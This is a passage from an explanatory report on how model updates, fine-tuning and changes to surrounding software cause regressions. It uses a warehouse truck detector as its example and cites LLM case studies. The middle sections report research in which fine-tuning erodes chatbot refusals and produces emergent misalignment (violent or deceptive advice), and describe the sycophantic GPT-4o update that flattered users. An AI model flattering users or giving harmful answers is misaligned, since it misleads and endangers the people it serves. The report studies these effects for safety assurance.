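Similar losses occur in language models that write whole programs. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that gives two models the same programming tasks, ten times each. It tests the resulting programs, scans them for common faults, and compares the speed and memory use of the correct ones. The study used 164 short puzzles and 1,140 tasks closer to everyday programming.

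When OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced the older GPT-3.5-turbo, the share of incorrect programs fell 4 percentage points on the puzzles but rose 12 points on the everyday tasks. On the everyday tasks, programs that used something they had not declared or imported, such as a library of ready-made functions, became 52 points more common. A programmer can often fix that mistake by adding one line, but software that runs the programs automatically would fail.

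These figures are differences between totals, so they leave out flips that cancel each other, but they do set a minimum for negative flips. The change in accuracy is PFR − NFR, so a fall of 12 points means that at least 12% of the cases were negative flips.

An update can also damage qualities other than correctness, such as speed. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, wrote more correct programs than GPT-4o on both sets of tasks, but its programs ran slower on 80% of the puzzles. Suppose the truck's new detector finds more people but takes 0.3 seconds longer to process an image. At 2 metres per second, the truck would travel another 60 centimetres before it starts to slow, even for people whom both detectors find.

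Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted flips case by case between successive versions of language models that anyone can download, including Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They tested the models on exam questions, mathematics and programming. Each model always chose its most probable next word, so random word choice could not cause the flips. They divided the number of negative flips by the number of cases the old model got right, not by all the cases. For the truck, this would give 130 out of 9,500, or 1.4% instead of 1.3%. The difference is much larger when the old model was often wrong.

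| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +35.6 | 32 of 657 (4.9%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Harder mathematics (MATH) | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |
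| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Short programs (HumanEval) | +6.1 | 17 of 86 (19.8%) |

The highest rates partly reflect luck. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and if it guesses again after an update, it will lose three-quarters of those correct answers even though no real ability has disappeared. The school mathematics result for Qwen is closer to the situation of a safety function, because the old model already solved about nine problems in ten. The new version failed on 2.6% of the problems the old one had solved, although it was better overall.

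### Predicting which cases will flip

If engineers could tell in advance which cases would flip, they could send those to the old model or to a person. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signals. Some measure how confident a model is in its answer. Others compare the two versions, for example by how much the probability of the old model's answer drops in the new model. A signal's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen non-flip, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

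No signal was best everywhere. On the MMLU-Pro exam questions, the new model's low confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 when Sheng and Lu tested only the questions that the old model had answered correctly, which nobody can identify in service. When they included all the questions, the score dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63. Comparisons between versions helped more often with code and harder mathematics, though not for every update.

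Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model in three of the updates. For Gemma on short programs, a comparison signal caught 5 of the 17 flips (29.4%) and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, whereas the new model's confidence caught none. In the other two updates, the comparison signals caught a similar share but didn't raise accuracy, because the old model got other cases wrong that the new one had right. Sheng and Lu picked these signals after seeing the results, so an engineer should expect them to work less well on a new update.

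The models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, and Sheng and Lu switched off reasoning in the only one that had a mode for it. Larger models may flip less often or more predictably. But Yan and colleagues had already found the same difficulty with photographs. Models tended to be uncertain about the photographs that flipped, though this uncertainty did not clearly separate them from the rest.

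### Training the new model to keep old successes

The manufacturer could instead try to prevent flips during training by making the new model copy the old one only where the old one was right. Copying the old model everywhere would bring the NFR to zero, but it would also preserve every old mistake.

#### Focal distillation

In ordinary distillation, a new model learns to reproduce the outputs of an old one. Yan and colleagues adapted this into focal distillation, which works as follows for each training image:

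1. The old and new models both process the image and give each possible answer a score.
2. The new model receives the usual penalty for giving the correct answer too low a probability.
3. It receives a further penalty for the distance between its scores and the old model's scores.
4. The further penalty has a weight of α, or α + β if the old model was right.
5. The training program adjusts the new model's weights to reduce the total.

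With α = 1 and β = 5, departing from the old model costs six times as much where the old model was right. The results for retraining the same small ImageNet model show what this achieves:

| How the new model was trained | Error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| With more weight on images the old model got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| With ordinary distillation | 31.12% | 3.90% |
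| With focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| As an ensemble of 16 models, replacing another such ensemble | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Focal distillation removed more than 60% of the negative flips and raised the error rate by only 0.18 percentage points. But its weights have to be chosen carefully, because setting β to 20 raised the negative flip rate to 6.94%, higher than with no treatment, and the error rate to 33.55%.

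Reducing negative flips can also sacrifice much more accuracy when the new model could improve a lot on the old one. In one experiment, the new model was larger than the old one and had more training data. Focal distillation lowered the NFR from 3.56% to 2.34% but raised the new model's error rate from 23.81% to 28.56%. By the formula for the change in accuracy, the PFR dropped from about 15.1% to 9.5%. The method lost between four and five positive flips for every negative flip it prevented. A low NFR can therefore simply mean that the new model copies the old one more closely.

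In tests by Xie and colleagues, a form of distillation reduced the average NFR over seven text tasks from 4.31% to 2.99%, and accuracy improved slightly. However, the NFR rose on two of the tasks.

#### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models by averaging their scores or taking a vote. Suppose a single training run has a 70% chance of producing a detector that finds a particular half-hidden person. The probability of a negative flip, where one run's detector finds her and the next run's misses her, is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%. If each version is a majority vote among five independently trained detectors, the chance of finding her rises to 84%, and the probability of a negative flip falls to 14%.

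Ensembles also make a model's mistakes more consistent. A person whom a single run finds only 30% of the time has the same 21% chance of a negative flip. Voting lowers this to 14%, but because the five detectors together miss her 84% of the time, up from 70% for a single run.

The ensembles in the table had the fewest negative flips and the lowest error rate, but they had 187 million parameters instead of 12 million and had to run 16 models for every image. Yan and colleagues consider this impractical on a large scale and treat ensembles as a target for methods that need less computation. On a truck, 16 detectors would need a much more powerful computer or more time for each image, which would delay braking. Xie and colleagues used only five models. This reduced the average NFR from 4.31% to 1.90% when the underlying language model stayed the same, but only from 4.57% to 3.63% when a larger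 one replaced it.

#### Weight interpolation

Schumann and colleagues found a way to get some of the same benefit from a single model. They start the new training from the old model's weights, train on all the old and new data, and then mix the two sets of weights:

final weight = a × old weight + (1 − a) × new weight

If a weight is 0.2 in the old model and 0.6 in the new one, and a is 0.5, the final weight is 0.4. Setting a to 1 gives the old model, and setting it to 0 gives the new one. Engineers can try many values of a without retraining, and the final model runs as fast as either original.

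For the voice assistant, this reduced the NFR from 3.3% to 1.4%, while accuracy stayed at 83.4%. For the bank questions, the NFR fell from 3.0% to 0.8% and accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.5%, which is within the experiment's margin of error. Part of the benefit comes from starting training from the old weights, which alone lowered the NFR for the bank questions to 1.6%. Averaging 16 new models before mixing in the old one reduced the voice assistant's NFR to 0.7%, but took 16 times as much training.

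Weight interpolation requires both models to have the same design. The new model's training must start from the old model's weights, because the weights halfway between two unrelated models usually give a poor model. The method also failed in one of the six experiments, which added a new category of news articles. There, interpolation gave a negative flip rate (NFR) of 3.6%, compared with 3.5% for normal retraining.

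Schumann and colleagues point out that with interpolation, engineers could also quickly adjust *a* if users complain about an update. This is convenient for a voice assistant and tempting for the truck, but each value of *a* gives the truck a different detector, which needs its own tests.

#### Constraints in preference training

Chatbots go through preference training, in which they learn to give the kinds of answers that people rate more highly. This can make good answers worse. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a constraint meant to limit this. During training, the method uses a measure of quality to find answers that have become worse than the original model's, and pulls the new model back towards the original on those cases only. The paper reports less regression and good overall performance. The method needs the original model throughout training, and it can protect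 only what the measure of quality detects, so it might miss a chatbot becoming more pleasant but less accurate.

#### Keeping resistance to attack

An update can also make a model easier to fool. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a model get it wrong. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) defines a robustness negative flip as a case in which no permitted alteration of an input fools the old model, but at least one fools the new model. Normal testing can miss this because the new model may still be right about the unaltered input.

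Angioni and colleagues start with a new model that is already more resistant on average than the old one. For each training image, a program searches for the most damaging small alteration. Training then penalises the new model for misclassifying the altered image, for departing from the more resistant model it started as, and for departing from the old model if the old model withstood the alteration. Angioni and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, using seven published models designed to resist attack, and report that it limited both kinds of negative flip better than the alternatives they tried, including focal distillation.

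The extra computation comes from the search for alterations, which the program repeats for every image in every round of training. To limit it, the team used a fast, single-step search, which is usually less thorough than a slow one. They also proved that a constraint against flips does not reduce the rate at which a model's average performance approaches the best possible as the training data grows. The proof assumes that the training images and the images in use come from the same source, so it does not cover a warehouse that adds a night shift. It also concerns only average performance, so it does not guarantee how well the model handles crouching people.

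### Whether a net improvement justifies some flips

None of these methods reliably eliminates negative flips, so a manufacturer who refused to accept any could rarely release an update. Keeping the old detector would protect the 130 people whom only it finds, but it would miss the 280 whom only the new one finds. If all misses are equally harmful, that makes no sense. This is a good argument for updating software that sorts photographs, and anyone who rejects it for a truck needs to explain why.

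Some misses are more harmful than others. The new detector misses 60 more crouching people than the old one and 210 fewer others, so the update reduces total harm only if missing a crouching person is less than 3.5 times as bad as missing someone else. It could easily be worse than that, because a crouching person is slow to get out of the way and may be looking at a shelf.

Whether the update helps overall also depends on where the truck works. The update raises the miss rate for crouching people from 5% to 35% and lowers it for everyone else from 5% to 2.9%. Even if all misses are equally bad, it does more harm than good wherever more than about one person in 15 is crouching. Crouching people make up one in 50 of the test images, but they could be far more common in an aisle where staff pick goods from the bottom shelf. A worker who spends her day there takes on most of the new risk and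 gets little of the benefit.

The NFR also counts scattered and concentrated flips the same, though concentrated ones can be more dangerous. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second. If the new detector misses a walking person in one image and finds him in the next, the truck slows a tenth of a second late and travels 20 centimetres further. A hundred scattered flips like this might cause no harm. But if the detector fails because of a person's posture, it may miss that person in every image until the scanner stops the truck.

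Finally, a safety requirement normally sets a limit, and better performance elsewhere does not make up for breaking it. If the truck's risk assessment relies on the detector to find at least 90% of crouching people, the old detector passes with 95% and the new one fails with 65%, whatever its overall accuracy. Net improvement justifies updating a safety function only when the new version still meets every such limit and the remaining flips are scattered, similar in harm and measured on cases like those found where the system is used.

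The manufacturer could use both detectors rather than choose one, and have the truck slow whenever either reports a person. The truck would then miss only the 220 people whom both detectors miss. In this example, it would find all 200 crouching people, because each detector happens to find the ones the other misses. But detection would need twice the computing power, and the truck would also slow for both detectors' false alarms.

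## Fine-tuning and learning in service

The updates measured so far were meant to improve a model overall. Engineers often want a narrower change, such as fixing one fault at one customer's site, so they fine-tune the existing model on a small set of examples. This often changes other behaviour too, because the weights that produce the fault also produce much of the model's good behaviour.

Suppose the truck keeps slowing for coats that hang beside an aisle. In a greatly simplified detector, two shapes determine the score of an image:

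score = w₁ × torso + w₂ × legs

"Torso" is 1 if the image contains a torso shape and 0 if it doesn't, and "legs" works the same way. The weights are w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 0.3, so a standing worker scores 1.0. A hanging coat has a torso shape but no legs, so it scores 0.7. That exceeds the setting of 0.6, so the truck slows.

An engineer fine-tunes the detector on pictures of coats alone, with a target score of 0. Training lowers w₁ to 0 but leaves w₂ at 0.3, because the pictures contain no legs and changing w₂ would not alter their scores. The truck now ignores coats and passes every test on them. But it also ignores a standing worker, because she scores only 0.3.

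Weights of 0 and 1 would have handled both cases correctly, and training would have produced them if the engineer had included pictures of workers. In a real detector, each ability depends on many weights, so the engineer can't see which abilities share weights or be sure which old pictures to include.

### Harmless data and safety training

Most of the evidence about these side effects comes from language models. Chatbots learn to refuse harmful requests during safety training. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chatbots on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave them harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the replies.

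| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (with images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Harmful requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others in both models and with every dataset. A customer who checked only a few other topics could therefore miss most of the loss of safety. Adding 500 examples of safe behaviour to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, but adding 1,000 gave 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

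Those models are old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had refused almost every harmful request. After just 100 harmless examples, the share of unsafe replies rose to 85.7% in the worst result among several models and datasets, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Random examples, and even those that conflicted least with safety training, did comparable damage, although earlier researchers had blamed a few unusual examples that conflict with it. If Guo and colleagues are right, a company can't protect a model by screening the fine-tuning data alone.

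### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples in one subject can also make it behave badly in unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a quick way to make money. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports it in 20% of answers to eight selected questions but only 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

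*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 questions on each. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but the matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is less likely to spot, did slightly more harm than absurd ones. However, most of this data was artificial. With naturally occurring human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

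#### Two explanations

Nadaf distinguishes two kinds of explanation. In the first, bad answers are evidence of the sort of author who would write them, and training shifts the model towards that sort of author on every subject. In the second, training happens to change weights that also control unrelated behaviour, much as the coat pictures changed the torso weight.

The evidence for the former comes from experiments on the models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Nadaf identified a similar structure in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking a random structure of the same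 size changed nothing. But the block also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, so it is not yet a way to fine-tune safely. The judged answers also did not reproduce the original contrast, because models trained on the security-course version were misaligned at least as often as the others.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that fine-tuning shifted internal activity in similar directions on training questions and unrelated ones. Both explanations fit this result. The evidence for each also comes from a different mix of models and data, so Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, regard the question as open.

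#### How often it happens and how easily it reverses

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out items on the subject of the fine-tuning. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is:

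(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, scores 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Llama-3.3-70B at 0.306, and showed no clear relation to model size. The near-zero result may reflect the method more than the model, because the fine-tuning could alter only some of the weights in 48 of that model's 64 layers. Ministral also lost general ability, which may account for part of its high score.

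The usual short test missed some of the damage, which matters to anyone who has to approve a change. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, yet their average discrimination score was 0.18. Each combination of model and dataset was trained only once, so the exact figures could change with another random seed.

Further fine-tuning can repair a misaligned model, but the repair may be partial or less robust than it first appears. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues at first seemed to need only 40 examples of good financial advice, and the repaired model resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team matched their lengths, the rapid repair largely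 disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example of partial repair in a model that describes pictures. Harmless fine-tuning lowered the misalignment score of one reply from 95 to 55 out of 100, but the reply was still judgmental and stereotyped.

A common shortcut in change control is to test a modified part mainly on the behaviour the modification was meant to affect. This evidence undermines that shortcut, although it doesn't imply that the truck's detector could acquire a persona.

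### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change to ChatGPT shows how a side effect can get past an experienced company's tests. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation published the following week, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

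The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal, based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, to reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and highly rated answers become more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

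The accounts give no weights for these signals, but invented numbers show how a modest shift can reverse a preference:

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total with 20% weight on ratings | Total with 40% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Nobody has to decide to reward flattery. It wins as soon as the ratings count for more than a third of the total.

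Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related issues such as emotional reliance.

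The company therefore had to choose between trusting favourable numbers and trusting a few people's unease. It trusted the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that training had just begun to use as a reward. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well in the trial as well as in training.

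OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It watched early use for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to give more weight to expert testers.

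Unlike the laboratory experiments, this was a deliberate attempt to improve a product that 500 million people used each week. But OpenAI wrote both accounts and described its diagnosis as early, so it remains uncertain how much the new signal mattered compared with the other changes.

### Catastrophic forgetting

OpenAI trained its update, tested it and then released it. A system that learns in service skips that sequence, and each adjustment can make it lose something it had learned. The truck that stopped detecting workers after it was trained on coats is a small example of this loss, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

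The size of the loss depends on how far training moves the weights and how sensitive the old ability is to that movement. If the model starts out with almost no error on the old task, the error grows by roughly:

½ × c × d²

Here d is the distance the weights move, and c, the curvature, measures how steeply the error rises as they move away from their old values. In this example, the error is half the squared difference between a score and its target, and the curvature is 1. The torso weight moved by 0.7, so the error for a standing worker rose by ½ × 0.7², or 0.245.

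Damage grows with the square of the distance, so small updates in the same direction add up quickly. Ten equal steps do a hundred times the damage of one. The tenth step alone adds only 19 times as much as the first, so someone who compares each version with the one before might approve all ten. The IET suggests automated tests against the original pass criteria, and these would measure the cumulative change.

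Curvature also helps explain why some abilities are more fragile than others. Guo and colleagues measured it before and after fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples. In part of the network's last layer, curvature rose 11.2-fold for refusing harmful requests but only 1.2-fold for answering science questions, which left refusals much more vulnerable to further changes to the weights. The model still retained the ability to refuse. Signals for refusal formed inside it, but stronger signals for compliance overrode them, and a few safety examples restored the old behaviour.

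Fine-tuning often does less damage to ordinary abilities. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, Ministral-3-14B lost an average of 6.7 percentage points on tests of science knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9. The other six models' averages changed by less than two points, and some improved. These changes followed a single round of fine-tuning, whereas a model in service might go through hundreds.

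Long periods of learning can also cause loss of plasticity. In their review of earlier work, Rao and colleagues explain that networks that keep learning gradually get worse at learning anything new. A truck that learned for years might forget how to recognize crouching people and then be slow to relearn it.

### Feedback loops

Keeping old pictures in the training data reduces forgetting, but it does not help if the new pictures are misleading. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. The GPT-4o update contained part of such a loop, since people rated the model's answers and the ratings shaped the next version. OpenAI withdrew that version before the loop could repeat many times.

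The truck could create a feedback loop without any ratings. Suppose people appear in 20% of the images from aisle 7. The truck slows whenever it detects someone, so it often blocks the aisle, and staff start taking another route. Soon people appear in only 5% of the images. The detector retrains each month on the latest images and learns that this aisle is usually empty.

For people in plain view this hardly matters. But consider a worker half hidden behind a pallet, whose shape is eight times as likely to appear when a person is there as when nobody is. A well-calibrated detector combines this evidence with how common people are in the aisle:

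odds of a person = (share of images with people / share without) × 8

With a share of 20%, the odds are 0.25 × 8 = 2, a probability of 0.67. With a share of 5%, the odds are about 0.42, a probability of 0.30. This is below the setting, which is still 0.6, so the truck no longer slows for her.

Traffic in aisle 7 now flows freely, and the staff come back. Whether the detector recovers depends on who labels the new images. If people do, the share returns to 20% and the truck slows again, although this may restart the cycle. If the detector labels its own images, it marks every half-hidden person as empty floor. Suppose half the people in the aisle are half hidden:

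| Month | Actual share of images with people | Share according to the detector's labels | Score for a half-hidden worker | Does the truck slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5%, after staff leave | 5% | 0.67 | Yes |
| 2 | 20%, after staff return | 10% | 0.30 | No |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 0.47 | No |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 0.47 | No |

From the third month on, the error sustains itself. If the test images came from the same self-labelled records, testing would not reveal the error, because the detector's output would match its own incorrect labels. Only the laser scanner would still protect the half-hidden workers.

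Rewards can create a loop in which a system seeks out more of whatever it is rewarded for. The IET describes a hypothetical autonomous truck that receives a reward for each person it detects and might therefore go looking for people. If it could choose its own route, it would learn to take the busiest aisles.

### Frozen models and models that learn in use

A frozen model is not subject to these loops until somebody retrains it. The manufacturer can still collect images from every truck, but the detector in use stays the same until engineers install a new version. The IET calls this static or offline learning, as opposed to dynamic or online learning, where the system changes while it operates.

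| | Frozen between releases | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|
| Response to new conditions | Waits for the next release | Begins at once |
| Forgetting | Engineers can look for it before release | May appear first during work |
| Trucks in a fleet | All run the same detector | Gradually come to run different ones |
| Experience from the fleet | Counts towards one version | Spreads over many versions |

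Learning in service can make rare failures much harder to detect, because each version gets less use. A fleet of 50 trucks, each running 4,000 hours a year, gives one frozen detector 200,000 hours of use a year. If each truck's detector instead learned separately and changed once a week, each version would have about 77 hours of use before the next replaced it.

For lower-risk applications, the IET accepts learning after deployment, provided engineers verify and validate the system again before each learned change enters operation. Verification checks that the system meets its requirements, and validation checks that it suits its intended use. In the IET's example, the learning takes place in a separate monitoring system that cannot influence the work. On the truck, a copy of the detector could learn from the day's images while the approved version stayed in control, frozen between checks.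 The working group also warns that operational data can move a model away from its original objective, either accidentally or deliberately.

The best argument for letting a model learn in service is that a frozen model becomes less safe when conditions change. Suppose a truck's detector misses 5% of people when new, and changes in the warehouse raise that rate by half a percentage point every week. The manufacturer takes four weeks to train and check a version and releases one every 12 weeks. The detector in use is then between 4 and 16 weeks out of date, or 10 on average, so its average miss rate is 10%. A detector that learns continuously, with nobody checking its updates, might stay at 5% except in one week out of 50, when a bad update raises the rate to 35%. Its average miss rate is 5.6%, so people would be safer overall with the unchecked detector.

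Faster checks weaken this argument. If the manufacturer could train and check a version in one week and release one every week, the detector would be a week and a half out of date on average and would miss 5.75% of people. That is almost as good as learning in use, and the checks might catch the update that would have caused the bad week. Learning in use has a large advantage only if conditions change substantially during a check.

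If a drum of oil leaks across an aisle, the floor becomes slippery within minutes, and a truck that relies on last month's estimate of its stopping distance will brake too late. It would be reasonable to let the truck learn from its own braking if engineers limit what it may learn. They might let it adjust only its estimate of the floor's grip, within a range they have already tested. The truck could lower this estimate immediately, which makes it brake earlier, but raise it again only after someone has checked the floor. The IET likewise suggests that a separate safeguarding system, which keeps the AI within safe boundaries, might reduce the work of re-validating the system, and that engineers may be able to relax the checks as they gain experience from real applications.

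This answer works for grip because less grip always calls for more caution. No direction of change in the detector's weights is always safe, because the same adjustment can raise the score for one worker and lower it for another.

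## Changes that bypass assessment

Engineers have an obvious reason to retest a detector after retraining it. Many other events change what a learned component does without giving engineers an obvious reason to retest it, because the model's file stays the same or because another company replaces it without telling them. Change control normally starts with a request to modify something, so nobody retests the model if there is no request or if the request seems to have little to do with the model.

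### Settings and surrounding software

Consider the program that shrinks the truck's camera images. A person's height in the shrunken image, in pixels, is roughly:

pixels = f × height / distance

The number f depends on the lens and on how much the program shrinks the image. If f is 400 and the detector needs a figure at least 40 pixels tall, it can find people up to ten times their own height away. That is 17 metres for someone standing (1.7 metres tall) and 9 metres for someone crouching (0.9 metres).

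A programmer now halves the size of the images to save computing time. This halves f, so the ranges drop to 8.5 metres for standing people and 4.5 metres for crouching people. The truck has to slow for anyone within 6 metres, so it slows too late for crouching people. A quick trial with a standing colleague would succeed, and comparing the detector's file with the approved copy would show no difference.

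#### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a problem of this kind with Claude Code, a product in which Claude writes and edits software. Anthropic's April 2026 report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced weeks of complaints to three changes in the software around the models. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

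| Change | In effect (2026) | Purpose | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | "Slightly lower intelligence" in Anthropic's tests |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper restarts | Forgetfulness and repetition, with no figure |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Shorter replies | 3% on one evaluation |

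Reasoning effort controls how long Claude thinks before it acts. At the high setting, it sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Anthropic's tests suggested that medium effort would be much faster for most tasks and only slightly less capable, so the company made it the default and told users why. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and after five weeks the company changed it back. Anthropic had assessed the trade-off but misjudged how much users would mind.

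The second change contained a programming error. Claude normally keeps a record of its earlier reasoning, which it can consult to see why it made a particular edit. When a user returned after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, because processing it again would take a lot of computation. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. If a programmer came back from lunch and Claude reasoned through five more steps, it would remember only the latest step instead of all five. Claude kept working but lost track of why it was doing the work. The deletions also increased the computation needed for each request, which Anthropic thinks is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

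The third change added one line to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. The line limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line.

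The timing of the three changes helps explain why their combined effect was hard to diagnose. Two were active from 26 March to 7 April, but one of them, the deletion error, affected only people who had left a session idle, so two users could have quite different experiences on the same day. None of the three was active from 10 to 16 April, and then the length limit arrived along with a new model, so a user could see the product recover and get worse again. Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

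Two unrelated experiments made the deletion error even harder to find. One ran only on the company's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, which happened to suppress the error in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

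The 3% figure is the only measured loss, and Anthropic does not say whether it means percentage points or a share of the earlier score. The complaints suggest a larger loss. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". But complaints are a poor measure of how large the loss was, and no outside test separates the three effects.

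Anthropic reviewed and tested these changes, but the tests were too narrow to cover the effects that a line of instructions or a memory-saving measure can have on a model's behaviour. The company has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep removing lines individually to measure their effects. More of its staff will use the same version as customers, and any change that might make Claude less capable will get a longer trial and a gradual release. Anthropic is also improving its automated code review, after finding that Opus 4.7 could spot the deletion error when given all the relevant code, whereas Opus 4.6 could not.

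Testing on each model matters because the same prompt change can help one and harm another. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested the effect of adding general rules to the prompts of two small models. When the task was to answer questions from supplied documents and cite them, Qwen 2.5 went from passing 26 of 30 cases to passing 9, while Llama 3 went from 19 to 22. On a different task, extracting data in a strict format, the same rules raised Qwen's score from 4 to 22. Commey wrote the prompts and the tests and ran each case only once, so the exact scores are unreliable. But a fall of 17 cases out of 30 is too large to dismiss, and an engineer who checked only the data extraction would have missed it.

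#### Faults in the machinery that runs a model

A model's behaviour also depends on the computers that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes infrastructure faults during August and September of that year. One fault initially sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. After a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

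The third fault resembles the truck's 2-metre correction. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround because the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word. In August they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been masking a deeper error in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and once it was gone that error began to affect replies.

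Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which makes an average score insensitive to faults in the underlying system. The company also admitted that it had no clear way to connect complaints with particular changes. When complaints increased sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected the traffic adjustment made that day.

### Supplier updates

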